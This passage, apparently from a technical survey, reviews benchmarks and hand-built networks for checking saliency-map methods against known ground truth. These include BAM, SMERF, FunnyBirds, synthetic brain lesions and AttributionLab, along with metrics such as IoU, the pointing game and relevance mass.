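Another way to make part of an image uninformative is to pair every object with every scene equally often. The BAM benchmark, which Yang and Kim (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, does this by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. It has 100,000 images, 1,000 for each combination, so knowing the scene doesn't help predict the object, or vice versa. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

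The object network was right on 91.1% of the images, and on 93.1% after grey pixels replaced the scenes. The scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5% when the objects were removed. Neither network therefore needed the part of the image that its labels ignored. Yang and Kim also report that each network's accuracy fell to about 10% without the part it was trained to name, which was unavoidable because the images no longer showed what the network had to identify.

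BAM's guarantee is relative: the pasted dog matters more to the object network than to the scene network. The main score compares the average attribution $G$ inside the object's outline:

$$\text{model contrast} = G(\text{object network}) - G(\text{scene network})$$

Both networks receive the same image, so a method does not score higher for highlighting dogs merely because they are conspicuous. Grad-CAM had the highest contrast among the methods that produce saliency maps. Guided backpropagation drew the dog's edges in much the same way for both networks.

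A further test uses only the scene network. It checks whether a region gets less attribution when a pasted object covers it than when the original scene is visible. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did best on this test, although the plain gradient had scored low on model contrast. Yang and Kim conclude that the choice of method should depend on which kind of error matters most.

They also varied how informative the dog was. When only the bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene contained a dog, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's attributions closely followed this decline in the dog's effect, while those of the other saliency methods changed far less. Zhou and colleagues object that a scene network could always ignore the dog and rely on the forest. The 19-point drop shows that this network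 did not ignore the dog entirely, but nobody knows how much attribution the dog should receive.

In the last BAM test, an optimiser adjusts a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene leaves the network's logits almost unchanged. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the region much more attribution once the dog was there, in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim count these increases as false alarms, but some may be correct, because parts of the dog could raise the logit while other parts lower it by the same amount. The study's maps kept only positive attributions, so even a faithful map could highlight the dog.

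### Rules that combine several features

In all of these designs, one feature or region decides the label. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF to test what happens when a network has to combine several. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background: the letter A or B, a large box of 10 × 10 pixels and a small box of 4 × 4. Any object can be missing, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. SMERF applies seven different labelling rules to the same images. The table shows four of them, with the correct map for an image that contains a letter and both boxes.

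| Rule | Label is 1 when | Correct map highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | the large box is present | large box |
| Letter | the letter is B | letter |
| Both boxes | both boxes are present | both boxes |
| Conditional | the small box is present and so is the large one, or the small box is missing and the letter is B | both boxes |

Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on each rule and checked its accuracy separately for every combination of objects. Some combinations differ by a single object, so near-perfect accuracy on every combination shows that the network's answers follow the intended rule. Overall accuracy alone could hide a mistake on a rare combination.

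They counted a map as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. With the two single-feature rules, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Scores fell when irrelevant objects were present. With the five rules that combine features, integrated gradients only narrowly passed on average, and Grad-CAM's score dropped further. With one exception, no method succeeded on every combination for any of these rules. In Kim and colleagues' examples, integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have told which rule the network had learned.

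When photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, every method's worst-case score was far below one half, even for the single-feature rules. Scores were also lower for combined features when the classifier was AlexNet or VGG-16. SMERF can't test whether a map shows where something is missing, because a missing box could have been anywhere, so there is no particular place to highlight.

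Asking different questions about an image also changes the correct map without changing the pixels. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) builds on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. It provides masks for 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, and 100,000 complex ones. A question about the colour of the small sphere should give a different map from one about the material of the large cube, so a method that outlines every object should score poorly. The study tested ten methods on a Relation Network, which is designed to compare pairs of objects, and some of its findings contradicted earlier comparisons. The one-object mask may be too narrow, because finding the small sphere can also involve checking that the other objects don't fit the description.

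Masks usually show where the evidence is but not how much each piece matters. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, try to provide both. In one version, the network must predict a weighted sum of the numbers of circles, squares and crosses, with weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. A network that predicts this sum closely must have learned roughly how much each shape matters.

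Their classification version offers a weaker guarantee. With $n_1$ shapes of one kind and $n_2$ of another, the label is 1 if $n_1 - 0.5\,n_2 \ge 0$. No image in their shapes dataset has more than two of each kind, so the label is 0 only when $n_1$ is zero and $n_2$ is not. A network can therefore classify every image correctly from which shapes are present, without learning that one kind counts twice as much as the other. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues checked their ground truth by comparing it with LIME's maps, so using the dataset to test LIME would be circular.

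### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) renders cartoon birds whose parts can be left out for deletion tests. Each species has its own combination of beak (4 options), eyes (3), feet (4), tail (9) and wings (6). The dataset uses 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations and has 50,000 training and 500 test images, with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects. The training set includes birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that the remaining parts fit, so that deleting a part in a test doesn't produce an image unlike those the network was trained on.

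The differences between species do not fully determine which parts a network uses. If only one of the 50 species has a certain combination of tail and wings, those two parts identify it, but so might the beak and feet. Hesse and colleagues list every set of parts that is sufficient and compare the saliency map with the set it matches best. They also measure importance directly by removing one part at a time and recording how much the logit falls. As with trigger fragments, removing one part changes the logit little if another is sufficient. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified network that processes each part separately.

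They compared 24 combinations of network and explanation method using six such tests. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any of the networks. Many methods found the important parts, but none was reliable at ranking them by importance. Grad-CAM tended to miss parts, possibly because the parts are small compared with the cells of its grid. The order of the methods by performance also changed from one network to another.

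Hesse and colleagues tried real photographs as backgrounds in FunnyBirds, and their results barely changed, whereas in SMERF a natural background lowered every score. The scoring may explain the difference. SMERF divides the attribution on the relevant objects by the total attribution, so any attribution on the background lowers the score. Several FunnyBirds tests only compare the parts of the bird with one another.

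### Small shapes on crowded backgrounds

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, designed a dataset to be difficult for class activation maps (CAMs), the family of coarse maps that includes Grad-CAM. Each image has a filled or empty circle, square or triangle somewhere on a crowded picture from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shape's size, colour and rotation are random, and some shapes are very small. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had also used synthetic shapes with masks. It had ten classes of cartoon cells, some of which differed only in their number of tails, but its images were far less cluttered.

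All six classes use the same collection of backgrounds, so the background as a whole can't predict the class. The test backgrounds do not appear in training. A network that ignored the shape would be right about one time in six, and the four networks in the study reached about 99%. Domeniconi and colleagues treat any attribution to the background as an error. This is doubtful for the empty shapes, because a network can tell an empty circle from a filled one using the pixels inside it, which are all background when the circle is empty.

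They mainly used the dataset to test the scores that people rely on when no mask is available. They computed maps with ten methods and checked which scores agreed best with the true similarity between map and mask. Average Drop agreed least, and it also agreed least with the FunnyBirds results. This widely used score keeps only the highlighted parts of the image and measures how much confidence the network loses. It is easy to fool, because the network loses no confidence when a map marks the whole image as important. A deletion test called ROAD, which fills the gaps with a blend of the surrounding pixels, was more reliable. A new score that combines ROAD with two others did better than ROAD alone on the shapes, but no better on FunnyBirds.

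### Lesions in brain scans

Saliency maps have an obvious use in medical imaging, but they are hard to check there because experts can overlook evidence or disagree. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) added two circular lesions, each 10 pixels across, to half of their images and trained a network to detect them. One dataset used slices from brain MRI scans as backgrounds, and the other used Perlin noise, a smooth computer-generated texture. The lesions were identical in both datasets and covered about 0.6% of the image.

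The networks correctly classified 94.2% of the brain images and 98.3% of the noise images, averaged over three training runs, but the background's effect on the maps depended on the method. The plain gradient gave sparser, clearer maps on the brain scans, while guided backpropagation gave clearer maps on noise and mostly reproduced the background on the brain scans. Some methods highlighted lesions in images that had none, mostly in the brain scans. Budding and colleagues computed the maps from only one trained network per background, so some of the difference between backgrounds may come from the networks. They also had to leave the healthy images out of the scoring, because an image without a lesion has no lesion mask to compare the map with.

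A later study from an overlapping group solved the problem of the healthy class by putting lesions in every image. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, used brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five lesions to each slice, either all round or all irregular. The shape decides the label. They measured roundness from a lesion's area $A$ and perimeter $p$:

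$$\text{compactness} = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

This is 1 for a circle and smaller for any other shape. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

Oliveira and colleagues tested whether a network's earlier training affects its maps. They took one VGG-16 trained to classify ImageNet photographs and another trained to tell women's brain scans from men's, then trained both further on the lesions, varying how many layers they updated. To score each map, they took its highest-valued pixels, as many as the lesions contained, and measured the share that lay inside lesions. The ImageNet networks were more accurate, but among networks of similar accuracy, those that had started with brain scans gave better maps with every attribution method. Features left over from the ImageNet photographs may have disturbed the maps, especially when most layers kept their original weights. Scores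 also varied widely between images, even though the comparison included only the 2,371 that every network classified correctly.

However, the low scores are partly ambiguous because all the lesions in an image have the same type, so a network can determine the label from just one of them. Oliveira and colleagues observed that the maps generally missed some lesions, but the network may not have used those lesions. With four lesions of equal size, a map that correctly marked only one could score as low as 0.25.

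Background pixels can also help a classifier without predicting the label. In a simplified case, one pixel's brightness is the sum of lesion and tissue brightness, and its neighbour has the same tissue brightness but no lesion. Subtracting the neighbour isolates the lesion, so a good classifier uses the neighbour even though it doesn't predict the label on its own. Statisticians call such a pixel a suppressor variable, and *XAI-TRIS* (2023) creates suppressors with different kinds of background noise. Oliveira and colleagues treat highlighting a suppressor as a mistake, because they want maps to show which features are related to the label. If maps are meant to show what the network uses, highlighting the neighbour is correct. The lesion mask is therefore a better ground truth for which pixels are related to the label than for which pixels the network uses.

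Other researchers have adopted the dataset. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for comparing explanation methods, includes it, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses it as a benchmark.

### Compared with backdoor triggers

The main advantage of a purpose-built dataset is control. The experimenter can remove a wing, make the label depend on two boxes at once, or ensure that nothing else in the image is informative. But this controls only what is useful to learn, and the network may respond to other patterns as well. Ordinary networks have ghost backdoors, which are patterns that sway them even though nobody planted them, so a deliberate search would probably find some in networks trained on purpose-built datasets too. Some researchers gain more control by setting a network's weights by hand.

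Triggers are more realistic in that a backdoored network can keep nearly all of its normal accuracy, so it resembles the networks that people want to explain. A network trained on coin-toss labels learns nothing useful about birds, and one trained on SMERF learns only from images of white shapes. The lesion images look realistic, but Oliveira and colleagues concede that their distinction between round and irregular lesions has no immediate physiological basis.

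Triggers also take less work to set up, since researchers only need to stamp a small share of an existing dataset and train one network. Zhou and colleagues' method works on existing photographs too, but needs a new network for each edit. FunnyBirds required 26 hand-designed parts and a rendering program, though anyone can now download the images. Once the networks are trained, researchers can test another attribution method on any of these datasets without retraining, whereas ROAR requires retraining for each method.

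Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. The results so far only partly support this. The plain gradient failed on SMERF's simplest rules, tested with white objects on a black background, yet it was among the best at avoiding false alarms in BAM and did comparatively well on Budding and colleagues' brain scans. Grad-CAM did well in BAM, where the pasted objects are a third to half the size of the scene, but missed small parts in FunnyBirds. These studies used different networks and scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the planted features.

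## Building networks whose reasoning is known

High accuracy on a purpose-built dataset shows that a network uses planted features, but it may not use all of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with two sets of planted objects, some in the centre and some at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images while using only the objects at the edge. This is an example of what Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models can be equally accurate while relying on different information.

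Planting patterns in the training data doesn't control which of them a network learns to use, and the network may also respond to patterns that nobody planted. Some researchers therefore also constrain the network, either by setting its weights by hand, so that they know every step of the computation, or by cutting connections so that part of the image cannot affect the output.

### A detector for four pixels

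Suppose an image has four pixels in a row and only a red channel, with values from 0 (black) to 10 (bright red). The background has the value 2, and the network should count the pixels in a patch with the value 6. An experimenter can build the detector from four ReLUs:

$$t(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-7) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-8)$$

The function $t(x)$ is 0 up to $x=4$, rises to 1 at $x=5$, stays at 1 until $x=7$ and returns to 0 at $x=8$. The score is $S = t(x_1)+t(x_2)+t(x_3)+t(x_4)$. For the image (2, 6, 6, 2), $S$ is 2, and replacing either middle pixel with background lowers $S$ by 1. The true contributions are therefore 0, 1, 1 and 0.

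The input gradient is zero at all four pixels, because $t$ is flat at both 2 and 6. Integrated gradients instead returns $t(x_i) - t(x'_i)$ for each pixel, because each pixel enters the sum separately. This is correct whether the reference image $x'$ is all background or all black.

Now suppose the network also has a stray response to very dark pixels, which adds $0.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_i)$ to the score for each pixel. No pixel in the image has a value below 1, so the image's score and the true contributions stay the same. But an all-black image now scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, which changes the map that integrated gradients produces from a black reference.

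| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| True contribution | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, background reference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The values in the last row add up to zero, which is the difference between the scores of the image and the black reference, so the arithmetic of integrated gradients is correct. Its values differ from the true contributions because it compares the image with a black one, whereas the true contributions compare each pixel with the background. Even when the network is fully known, a pixel's "true" contribution depends on what the experimenter chooses to compare it with.

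### A network that counts colours

AttributionLab works on the same principle at a larger scale. Each image shows several patches, each in its own colour, on a uniform dark background, and the network has to name the colour that covers the most pixels. For a whole number $N$, a small group of neurons computes $I_N(x)$, which is 1 if a channel has exactly the value $N$ and 0 for any other whole number. The detector for the colour $(R,G,B)$ is

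$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

which is 1 only if all three channels match. Convolutional layers then count the matches, and the counts become the logits. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many as a small trained network called ResNet-8. Every pixel in a patch counts equally. After softmax, pixels of the other patch colours lower the probability of the target colour, so the ground truth includes negative contributions.

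Zhang and colleagues measured precision (how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully the map covers those pixels). They combined the two into an F1 score between 0 and 1 and counted any score below 0.5 as a failure.

Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black reference but passed when the reference was the background colour. Integrated gradients assigns no attribution to pixels that match the reference, so using the background colour keeps all attribution off the background. This reference is hard to choose for ordinary photographs, which have no single background colour.

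LIME's result depended on how it cut the image into superpixels. It failed with one standard segmentation algorithm, passed with another, and did best with Segment Anything, a large neural network that outlines objects. With patches of uniform colour, a good outline already reveals most of the answer. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often confused positive with negative contributions, so it passed only when the test ignored the sign. Grad-CAM passed for positive contributions when the ground truth was blurred to allow for its coarse maps.

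Zhang and colleagues also used the network to test deletion and insertion scores. They added channels that switch on when a pixel has a colour not found in the dataset, and connected them to the counting layers with random weights. The network behaves as before on normal images but unpredictably on altered ones, much like a trained network. They then compared each score's ranking of attribution methods with the ground-truth ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The extra channels lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion and from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion. Unfamiliar images can therefore make these scores less reliable even when nothing else about the test changes, though the insertion ranking did not match the ground truth very well before the change either.

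### Positive and negative contributions

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a convolutional network out of logical operations. If every neuron's output is clipped to the range from 0 to 1, then for inputs $a$ and $b$ that are either 0 or 1,

$$a \text{ AND } b = \mathrm{clip}(a+b-1), \qquad a \text{ OR } b = \mathrm{clip}(a+b), \qquad \text{NOT } a = \mathrm{clip}(1-a)$$

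The first layer detects patterns of 3 × 3 pixels, and the next layers combine these into symbols of 6 × 6 pixels. The last layers determine the class based on which positions contain a certain symbol. One class requires the symbol at two positions, another at exactly one of those two, and another at none of four positions.

To derive the ground truth, Brandt and colleagues trace the class score backwards through the network. AND and NOT pass their full influence to each input, while OR divides it among the active ones. At the first layer, each pixel's contribution is this influence times the detector's weight times the pixel's value. For example, each pattern has a row of pixels with values 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the detector's weights for them are 1, 0 and −1. With an influence of 1, the contributions are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The brightest pixel therefore has no effect and its right-hand neighbour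 counts against the class, which a mask of ones and zeros could not show.

They scored positive and negative contributions separately. Compactness is similar to precision and completeness to recall, and 1 is the best value for both.

| Method | Compactness, positive | Completeness, positive | Compactness, negative | Completeness, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
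| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation gave negative values to many pixels that did not count against the class, which a single combined score would have hidden. Grad-CAM's perfect score for negative compactness is meaningless because it never produces negative values and so can't misplace them.

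Integrated gradients clearly ranked first, but the definition of the ground truth favours it. In a linear network, integrated gradients with a black reference computes exactly weight times pixel value. Brandt and colleagues themselves point out that darkening pixels suits classes that require a symbol to be present better than it suits the others.

None of the 14 methods fully showed when an image belonged to a class because a symbol was missing. The detector for a missing symbol is inactive, and most gradient methods pass nothing back through an inactive ReLU. Grad-CAM also highlighted every copy of a symbol, including copies at positions that do not affect the class.

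Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) extend this approach to a hand-designed vision transformer in *BEAM*, presented at a conference in August 2026. They again report that saliency methods perform unevenly on positive and negative pixels, highlight irrelevant copies, and fail to explain absent features. They also report that the methods incorrectly explain outputs that depend non-linearly on the input.

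### Cutting connections in a trained network

An experimenter does not have to set any weights just to know where the evidence cannot be. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele took networks trained on ImageNet and controlled which parts of the image could reach the output. They built 2 × 2 grids using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

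In the usual version of this test, the whole grid passes through the network, and a map for one photograph's class should highlight that photograph's cell. But a dog in one corner can raise the network's score for a different breed in another, so a map that highlights both may be right. In DiFull (for "fully disconnected"), each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the classification layer. The output for the top-left photograph then cannot depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is wrong. A map's score is the share of its positive attribution that falls in the correct cell, which is 1 for a perfect map and 0.25 for an evenly spread one. The bottom-right cell contains a second photograph of the same class as the top-left one, to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

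The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were nearly perfect, since the gradient at a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected cell doesn't change the network's output. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class.

For example, suppose a feature map that responds to butterfly wings has the value 4 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the other two. The gradient of the top-left output is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.25 and multiplies the whole map by that average, so both butterflies get 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the score is only 0.5. Layer-CAM, a variant that multiplies each position by its own gradient, gives 4 to the top-left butterfly and 0 to the bottom-right one.

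Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull's separate processing is artificial, so they also designed DiPart ("partially disconnected"). In DiPart, the whole grid passes through the convolutional layers, but each cell still has its own classification layer. A neighbouring photograph can then affect the output only near the border. The results were very similar to DiFull's.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended the comparison to seven convolutional networks, with 2,000 maps per method for each test, and found the same pattern. They also tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network by fixed rules. One form of LRP localised very well, but they showed that rewriting a network without changing any of its outputs can make this method assign importance to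 pixels that have no influence.

Even a map that highlighted random pixels in the correct cell would get a perfect DiFull score, and Rao and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient. On ordinary grids, the gradient methods that had scored so well on DiFull placed positive attribution almost as often outside the correct cell as inside it.

Grad-CAM can fail even when no connections are cut after training. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most methods in the Grad-CAM family can still give that part positive scores.

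### Does a failure on a hand-built network matter?

A saliency method might fail on hand-built networks, which nobody uses in practice, and still work well on trained ones. AttributionLab's detectors ignore a colour that differs from their target by even one level out of 256, which a network trained on photographs would be unlikely to do. Zhang and colleagues concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and Brandt and colleagues concede that they gave up realism to obtain a ground truth.

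*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the objection. It applied the same methods to hand-built and trained networks that followed the same rules, though the inputs were mostly short lists of numbers instead of images. In a task where some inputs cancelled the effect of others, integrated gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one. For a logical OR, multiplying the gradient by the input gave an error of 3.29 on the hand-built network and 0.07 on the trained one.

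In most other comparisons, methods did worse on the trained network. For example, when the weight of one input depended on another, the error of integrated gradients rose from 0.000 on the hand-built network to 0.084 on the trained one. Such increases are hard to interpret, because a trained network follows the rule only approximately and the maps may correctly reflect its deviations. But these deviations can't easily explain why methods sometimes did better on the trained network. Lee and colleagues suspect that their hand-built network concentrates the cancellation in single neurons, where the gradient drops to zero, whereas training spreads it over many neurons. If so, some failures come from how the experimenter happened to write the network.

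Zhang and colleagues reply that attribution methods are supposed to work on any network of a given type. A single counterexample, even an artificial one, disproves that claim, but passing the test does not prove that a method works on every such network. On this view, anyone who wants to use a method that fails on a simple network whose reasoning is known has to show why it should be trusted on a harder one whose reasoning is unknown.

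That is a good answer to a general claim about a method, but an engineer usually cares about one particular network. The engineer needs to know the cause of the failure to judge whether the method is likely to fail on that network too. Grad-CAM averages its gradients in every network, so there is good reason to expect it to confuse copies of an object in other networks. The zero gradient in the four-pixel example depends on the input lying on a flat part of the function, and a trained network may or may not be flat around a given input.

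Hand-built networks also help expose programming errors, which affect trained networks just as much. Lee and colleagues built a classifier in which some inputs add the same amount to every logit and so cannot change the probabilities. DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference input back through the network, should assign these inputs no importance. The version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. It applied a normalisation step to the probabilities, but the method was designed to apply that step to the logits. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

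### Measuring the ground truth on a trained network

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid the objection by keeping the trained network and measuring what it uses. They reuse the part-removal test from FunnyBirds, a dataset of cartoon birds, and treat the change in the output when a part is removed as that part's true importance. This ground truth describes what the network learned, even if the network is often wrong.

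The framework extends the approach to black-and-white silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. To make a time series, the program traces the bird's outline and records the distance from each point to the bird's centre, so a wing becomes a stretch of the series. For tables, the framework provides a separate ground truth for each prediction, whereas earlier benchmarks often gave only one importance value per feature for the whole dataset.

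Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested six methods on a ResNet-50 with the silhouettes. Similarity to the ground truth was only 0.29 to 0.38 out of a possible 1. LIME had the lowest similarity but the highest score, 0.93, for separating relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. Integrated gradients scored 0.51 on that test, which is near chance. LIME's superpixels separated the bird from the background, but LIME did not divide the importance correctly among the bird's parts.

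On the tabular data, the plain gradient reached a similarity of 0.98, far higher than the other methods. A high score is almost guaranteed by definition, because the ground truth for that data is the change in output when a feature falls by one hundredth of its range, and a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change.

Measuring on a trained network also brings back some of the uncertainty that hand-set weights remove. As in the original FunnyBirds, removing one part changes the output little if another part is sufficient. The framework gives every pixel of a wing the same importance, although a network that sees only silhouettes may rely mainly on the wing's outline.

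## Scoring a map against the known region

Once experimenters have shown that the network relies on a planted feature, they can compare the saliency map with the ground-truth mask. About a dozen common metrics reduce this comparison to one number, and they often rank the same two maps differently. Some measure whether the map points to the right place, others whether it outlines the whole feature, and others whether the pixels it marks are the ones that change the prediction.

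One example shows how far apart the scores can be. An image of 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 in total) has a trigger of 40 × 40 pixels in its bottom-right corner. The trigger has 1,600 pixels, or 3.2% of the image. Four maps try to show it:

- The large box is 1 on a 60 × 60 square in the same corner and 0 elsewhere.
- The small box is 1 on a 20 × 20 square in the same corner and 0 elsewhere.
- The hazy map is 1 on the trigger and 0.1 everywhere else.
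- The blank map is 0 everywhere.

In the formulas below, $a_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, $M_i$ is the mask's value there (1 on the trigger, 0 elsewhere), $N$ is the number of pixels, $T$ is the set of trigger pixels, and $D$ is the set of pixels that the map marks as important.

### Overlap with the trigger

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap by the combined area:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|D\cap T|}{|D\cup T|}$$

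Intersection over union (IoU) is high only if the marked region covers the whole trigger and little else. The large box contains the trigger, so its IoU is 1,600/3,600, or 0.44. The small box lies inside the trigger, so its IoU is 400/1,600, or 0.25.

Most saliency maps have a different value at every pixel, so the experimenter must first decide which pixels count as marked. The simplest way is to keep pixels with values above a threshold. Lin and colleagues instead ran the Canny edge detector, which smooths the map and finds sharp changes in brightness, then drew the smallest rectangle containing all the edges.

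Researchers who use saliency maps to locate objects often count an IoU above 0.5 as a success and anything lower as a failure. Both boxes in the example fail. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that this rule scores an IoU of 49.9% the same as one of 1%. The rule can also hide room for improvement when success rates are high. On a collection of bird photographs, published success rates had reached 98.45%, but the IoU was only 73.12%.

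IoU combines two kinds of error, which recall and precision measure separately. Recall, $|D\cap T|/|T|$, is the share of the trigger that the map marks, and precision, $|D\cap T|/|D|$, is the share of the marked pixels that belong to the trigger. The large box has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.44, while the small box has a recall of 0.25 and a precision of 1. Marking the entire image is enough to maximise recall.

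Fixing the number of marked pixels closes this loophole and also makes a threshold unnecessary. The experimenter ranks all pixels by their value and takes the top $k$, where $k$ is the size of the trigger:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ precision} = \frac{|D_k\cap T|}{k}, \qquad k=|T|$$

With this choice of $k$, precision and recall are equal, which is why the score has several names. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* calls it relevance rank accuracy, and Oliveira and colleagues report it as explanation performance for brain lesions. It is also the trigger recall of Yang and colleagues when they mark as many pixels as the trigger has. They also use other values of $k$, for which trigger recall no longer equals precision.

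The hazy map has perfect top-$k$ precision because every trigger pixel ranks above every other pixel. The boxes are harder to score because many of their pixels are tied. If ties are broken at random, about 44% of the top 1,600 pixels drawn from the large box's 3,600 will be on the trigger.

### Pointing to the right place

The pointing game checks only the pixel with the map's highest value. If that pixel lies on the object, it counts as a hit, and the score is the number of hits divided by the number of attempts. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which named the test, lists two advantages: a map need not cover the whole object, and it needs hardly any processing before it is scored.

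That study also accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the object so that it could fairly include a method whose maps were only 7 cells across. This margin matters more for a small trigger than for a large object. In the example, it enlarges the target from 40 × 40 to 55 × 55 pixels, which nearly doubles a random point's chance of a hit, from 3.2% to 6.0%.

Maps with only two values have no single highest point. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) had this problem with its own method, which returns a region of a chosen size, so it added up regions of four sizes and blurred the sum. The pointing game therefore tested a combination of four maps, which differs slightly from the map a user would see.

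For objects with irregular outlines, the result also depends on whether the mask is a box or an exact outline, since a box includes background. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks. Methods in the Grad-CAM family usually scored highest when the target was a box, but scoring against exact outlines showed that this advantage came largely from the box test being too easy. A square trigger fills its box, so this problem mostly affects pasted objects and lesions.

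Another way to measure position is the distance between the centre $(u_D, v_D)$ of the marked region and the centre $(u_T, v_T)$ of the trigger:

$$d = \sqrt{(u_D-u_T)^2+(v_D-v_T)^2}$$

The centre of each box is off by 10 pixels horizontally and 10 pixels vertically, a distance of $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.1 pixels. You can't tell from this distance that one box is nine times as large as the other. *Weakly Supervised Localization using Deep Feature Maps* (2016) uses a simpler test that checks only whether the centre of the strongest region lies inside the object's box, and tests the object's extent separately with IoU. Both boxes in the example would pass the centre test.

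The measured distance depends on how the centre is computed, so a paper should state its method. If the centre is the average position of all pixels, weighted by their values, the hazy map's centre is 101 pixels from the trigger's, because the faint background shifts it towards the middle of the image. If the average includes only pixels above half the maximum value, the distance is zero.

### Scores that use the values themselves

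Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that falls on the trigger:

$$\text{relevance mass} = \frac{\sum_{i\in T} a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i}$$

*DAVE* (2026) calls this share the energy pointing game, although it doesn't depend on the highest point. The small box misses three-quarters of the trigger but still has a perfect relevance mass, because it marks nothing outside the trigger. The hazy map gets only 1,600/(1,600 + 4,857.6), or 0.25. Each background pixel has a tenth of the value of a trigger pixel, but there are about 30 times as many of them.

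Whether the hazy map's low score is justified depends on what the map's values mean. Integrated gradients divides the change in the network's output among the pixels. If it had produced the hazy map, it would have attributed three-quarters of that change to the background, which would be a serious error. If the values only rank the pixels, however, the haze is harmless.

Relevance mass also depends on the size of the trigger. The same haze would lower the score to 0.07 around a 20 × 20 trigger and raise it to 0.44 around a 60 × 60 trigger. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) computes relevance mass only for photographs in which the object covers more than 2% of the image. That rule would exclude a 20 × 20 trigger, which covers 0.8%, so backdoor tests with small triggers should instead compare methods only on triggers of equal size.

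The mean absolute distance, or L1 error, compares the map with the mask at every pixel:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |a_i - M_i|$$

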